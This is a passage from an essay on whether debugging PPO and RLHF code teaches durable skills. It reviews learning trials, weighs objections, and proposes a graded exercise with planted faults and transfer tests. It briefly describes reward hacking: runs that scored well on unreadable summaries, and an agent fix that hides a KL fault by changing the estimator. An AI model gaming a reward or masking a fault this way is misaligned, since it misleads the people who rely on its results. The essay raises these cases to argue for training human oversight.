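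In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who asked for explanations. Liu and colleagues (2026), in trials with 1,222 participants, found a drop of about 0.42 standard deviations in unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

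Fan thinks the outcome depends on who does the thinking, but she points out that no trial has randomly assigned who does it. Researchers can assign a tool, but people decide how to use it, and stronger learners may prefer explanations. In a review of the wider literature that she cites, only 21% of 56 studies had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

The tool's design also seems to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that, with bar-exam material, a purpose-built learning environment produced immediate gains 0.56 standard deviations larger than those from a plain assistant (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). The environment's gains were 0.34 standard deviations larger than those from an AI set up as a teacher, but that interval included zero. These immediate gains don't show how much people retained.

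None of these trials tests whether debugging a PPO loop improves judgment. Shen and Tamkin's trial is the closest, but it measured knowledge of one library right after an hour's work. It supports the narrower claim that people who get past errors on their own learn more about the tool they are using.

### Objections to the exercise

Much of what a student learns this way applies to only one library or algorithm. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues mark at least four details as notes on Hugging Face's Transformers library, including how it numbers positions during generation. They also had to first get OpenAI's original program running, which worked on only one type of machine, with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs.

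The facts students learn by debugging PPO don't transfer to other systems, but the methods might. Students could also debug a speech recognizer by computing one quantity in two ways that should agree, checking a number whose correct value is known, or training on a problem with an obvious answer. People who defend the exercise tend to assume that students will go on to use these methods elsewhere, but whether they do is an open question, so a fair test of the exercise has to include an unfamiliar task.

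A related complaint is that the time goes to trivial problems. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021) describes over a month spent on a performance problem caused by accidentally leaving one input feature unnormalized. Rahtz's project took eight months instead of the planned three, and getting his program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes 360 hours of work over six months. The first three months went to prerequisites, and the writer still felt "very much a beginner" at the end.

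Some of this debugging teaches diagnosis. The writer who lost a month also describes a policy that controlled one game unit well until it built a second, after which the units moved at random. The program was shuffling the units' position features at every step. Tracing the random movement back to the shuffling is good practice, but hunting for a fourth unnormalized input probably isn't.

A teacher can remove difficulties that don't teach the intended skill. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot study, participants without AI struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of them finished in time. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. In a PPO course, a supplied test suite for padding, positions and sampling settings would remove similar difficulties.

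Achiam places PPO after three simpler algorithms in his suggested order and warns that beginners who start with too many moving parts often lose weeks. Rahtz advises against writing the reinforcement learning algorithm yourself when it is one part of a larger system, because you will never know which part is broken. RLHF also needs a reward model, a reference policy and a sampler, so the usual exercise of writing the complete loop from scratch is a poor first project. Starting from a working program and breaking it in known ways avoids the problem because you know which part is faulty.

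Worked examples may also suit novices better than unaided search. A student who doesn't know what a normal KL curve looks like can stare at an abnormal one for hours without seeing the problem, while a written diagnosis shows which observation mattered and why. The usual reply appeals to what learning researchers call desirable difficulties. In Fan's summary, practice often produces more durable learning when it feels harder because people have to recall things and correct their own errors.

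But difficulty helps only if the student can work through it. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), whose study Fan reviews, compared kinds of AI feedback in a semester-long trial with 329 students. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect, and a combination of the two did better than either. This evidence is indirect because the trial measured whether students revised, not what they could do later. It suggests starting with a few worked diagnoses and giving concrete hints to students who get stuck, but no trial described here compares worked diagnoses with unaided debugging.

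The objection that has grown most is that coding agents can now do much of this work. An agent can write the loop, run the step-zero checks and propose a fix. Developers were already handing errors to chatbots before agents became common. In interviews for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers described pasting an error into ChatGPT and letting it produce the fix, and they worried about the effect on their debugging skills.

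One reply is that somebody has to judge the agent's work, and silent faults make that hard. A person who has never seen a KL estimate go negative for the wrong reason may accept a fix that only changes the estimator to make the number positive. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this kind of supervision in mind. They didn't test agents, but they expect them to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because people take less part in the work.

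This reply gets weaker as agents get better at checking their own work. It is strongest when the code has no bugs, as in the two 1B runs that earned high rewards for unreadable summaries. An agent told to raise the score would have had nothing to fix. Someone had to read the summaries and decide that the reward was measuring the wrong thing. If that judgment is the skill that stays useful as agents improve, people doing the exercise should spend more time practicing it and less time on off-by-one errors.

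### An exercise that would train and measure the skill

The following design is a proposal, and nobody has shown that it works. Students start with a correct PPO program for the smallest GPT-2 and a test suite that covers padding, position indices, the one-position shift, sampling settings and the step-zero checks. After one lesson with two worked diagnoses, they get a program, its log and twenty of its responses in each session.

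The planted faults have to pass the supplied tests, or the suite does the diagnosing. Six cases would cover a useful range.

| Case | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| KL penalty averaged over tokens instead of summed | Score rises fast, KL keeps climbing, text gets worse |
| Responses shuffled without their advantages | Score stays flat although every ratio starts at 1 |
| Value targets computed from whitened advantages | Explained variance never rises above zero |
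| Unfinished responses get −1 while finished ones average −5 | Score rises as the number of EOS tokens falls |
| Correct code, flawed reward model | Score rises, text gets worse, KL responds normally to β |
| Correct code, sound reward model | A noisy but healthy run |

Students don't know how many of the cases contain a fault. A 45-minute session would go like this:

1. The student reads the log and the responses, then lists the possible causes with a probability for each.
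2. The student picks a test from a price list, where each test costs a stated number of GPU hours from a fixed budget.
3. Before seeing the result, the student puts probabilities on three claims about it, which the teacher has written.
4. The student updates the list and either buys another test or stops.
5. The student writes a diagnosis of up to 150 words and predicts how the log will change after the fix.

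The teacher writes the claims because students who wrote their own could score well by predicting the obvious. Results come from stored runs, so students immediately see the result of a test that uses eight GPU hours of their budget. The budget is meant to recreate the pressure that led Rahtz to think before running experiments. Preparing ten tests for each of the six cases, with three seeds per test, takes 180 runs, or 30 GPU hours if a run averages ten minutes. After 20 minutes, a student who is stuck can give up a point for a concrete hint.

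Marks go to the reasoning, and the final score of the repaired program earns nothing.

| Component | Points | Needed for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 3 | Average Brier score of 0.10 or lower |
| Choice of tests | 2 | Cheap tests that separate the leading suspects come first |
| Diagnosis | 4 | Names the faulty step, or says there is none, and accounts for every symptom |
| Stopping | 1 | Buys no further tests once the evidence is sufficient |

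In the first case, a student might write that β is too low. That fits the rising KL but doesn't explain why a published value of 0.05 fails, so it earns one point out of four. A student gets full marks for explaining that the code divides the penalty by the response length. A student who raises β until the text improves, but doesn't find the cause, also gets one point. Two people should mark a sample of the answers independently, because the rubric isn't very useful if they disagree.

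To find out whether the skill transfers, students take a test before the course, after it and again a month later. The test uses a task they haven't practiced, such as debugging an image classifier whose test images have leaked into its training data, with a different library and no test suite provided. It should have three versions, given to different students in different orders, so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for progress. If scores rise on new PPO faults but not on this test, the students have learned to debug PPO but haven't shown that the skill transfers.

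These tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another platform and checking screen recordings. Participants also found answers by comparing questions, so each case should appear separately.

A second part of the test should reflect that graduates will work with agents. Students receive eight diagnoses written by a coding agent, four of them wrong, and give a probability that each is correct. They may run one test per diagnosis before answering. This measures whether they can supervise an agent, which now matters more for most jobs than working without one.

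A rise in scores over the course would still not show that debugging caused it, so some students need to take a different course of the same length for comparison. One group could study worked diagnoses of the same six cases, and another could solve them with an agent. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 15.7/d² students per group. That is 29 per group for a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's and 63 for a difference of 0.5. With a class of 30 split in half, only a difference of about one standard deviation or more is reliably detectable, so instructors of several courses would have to run the same test and pool their results.
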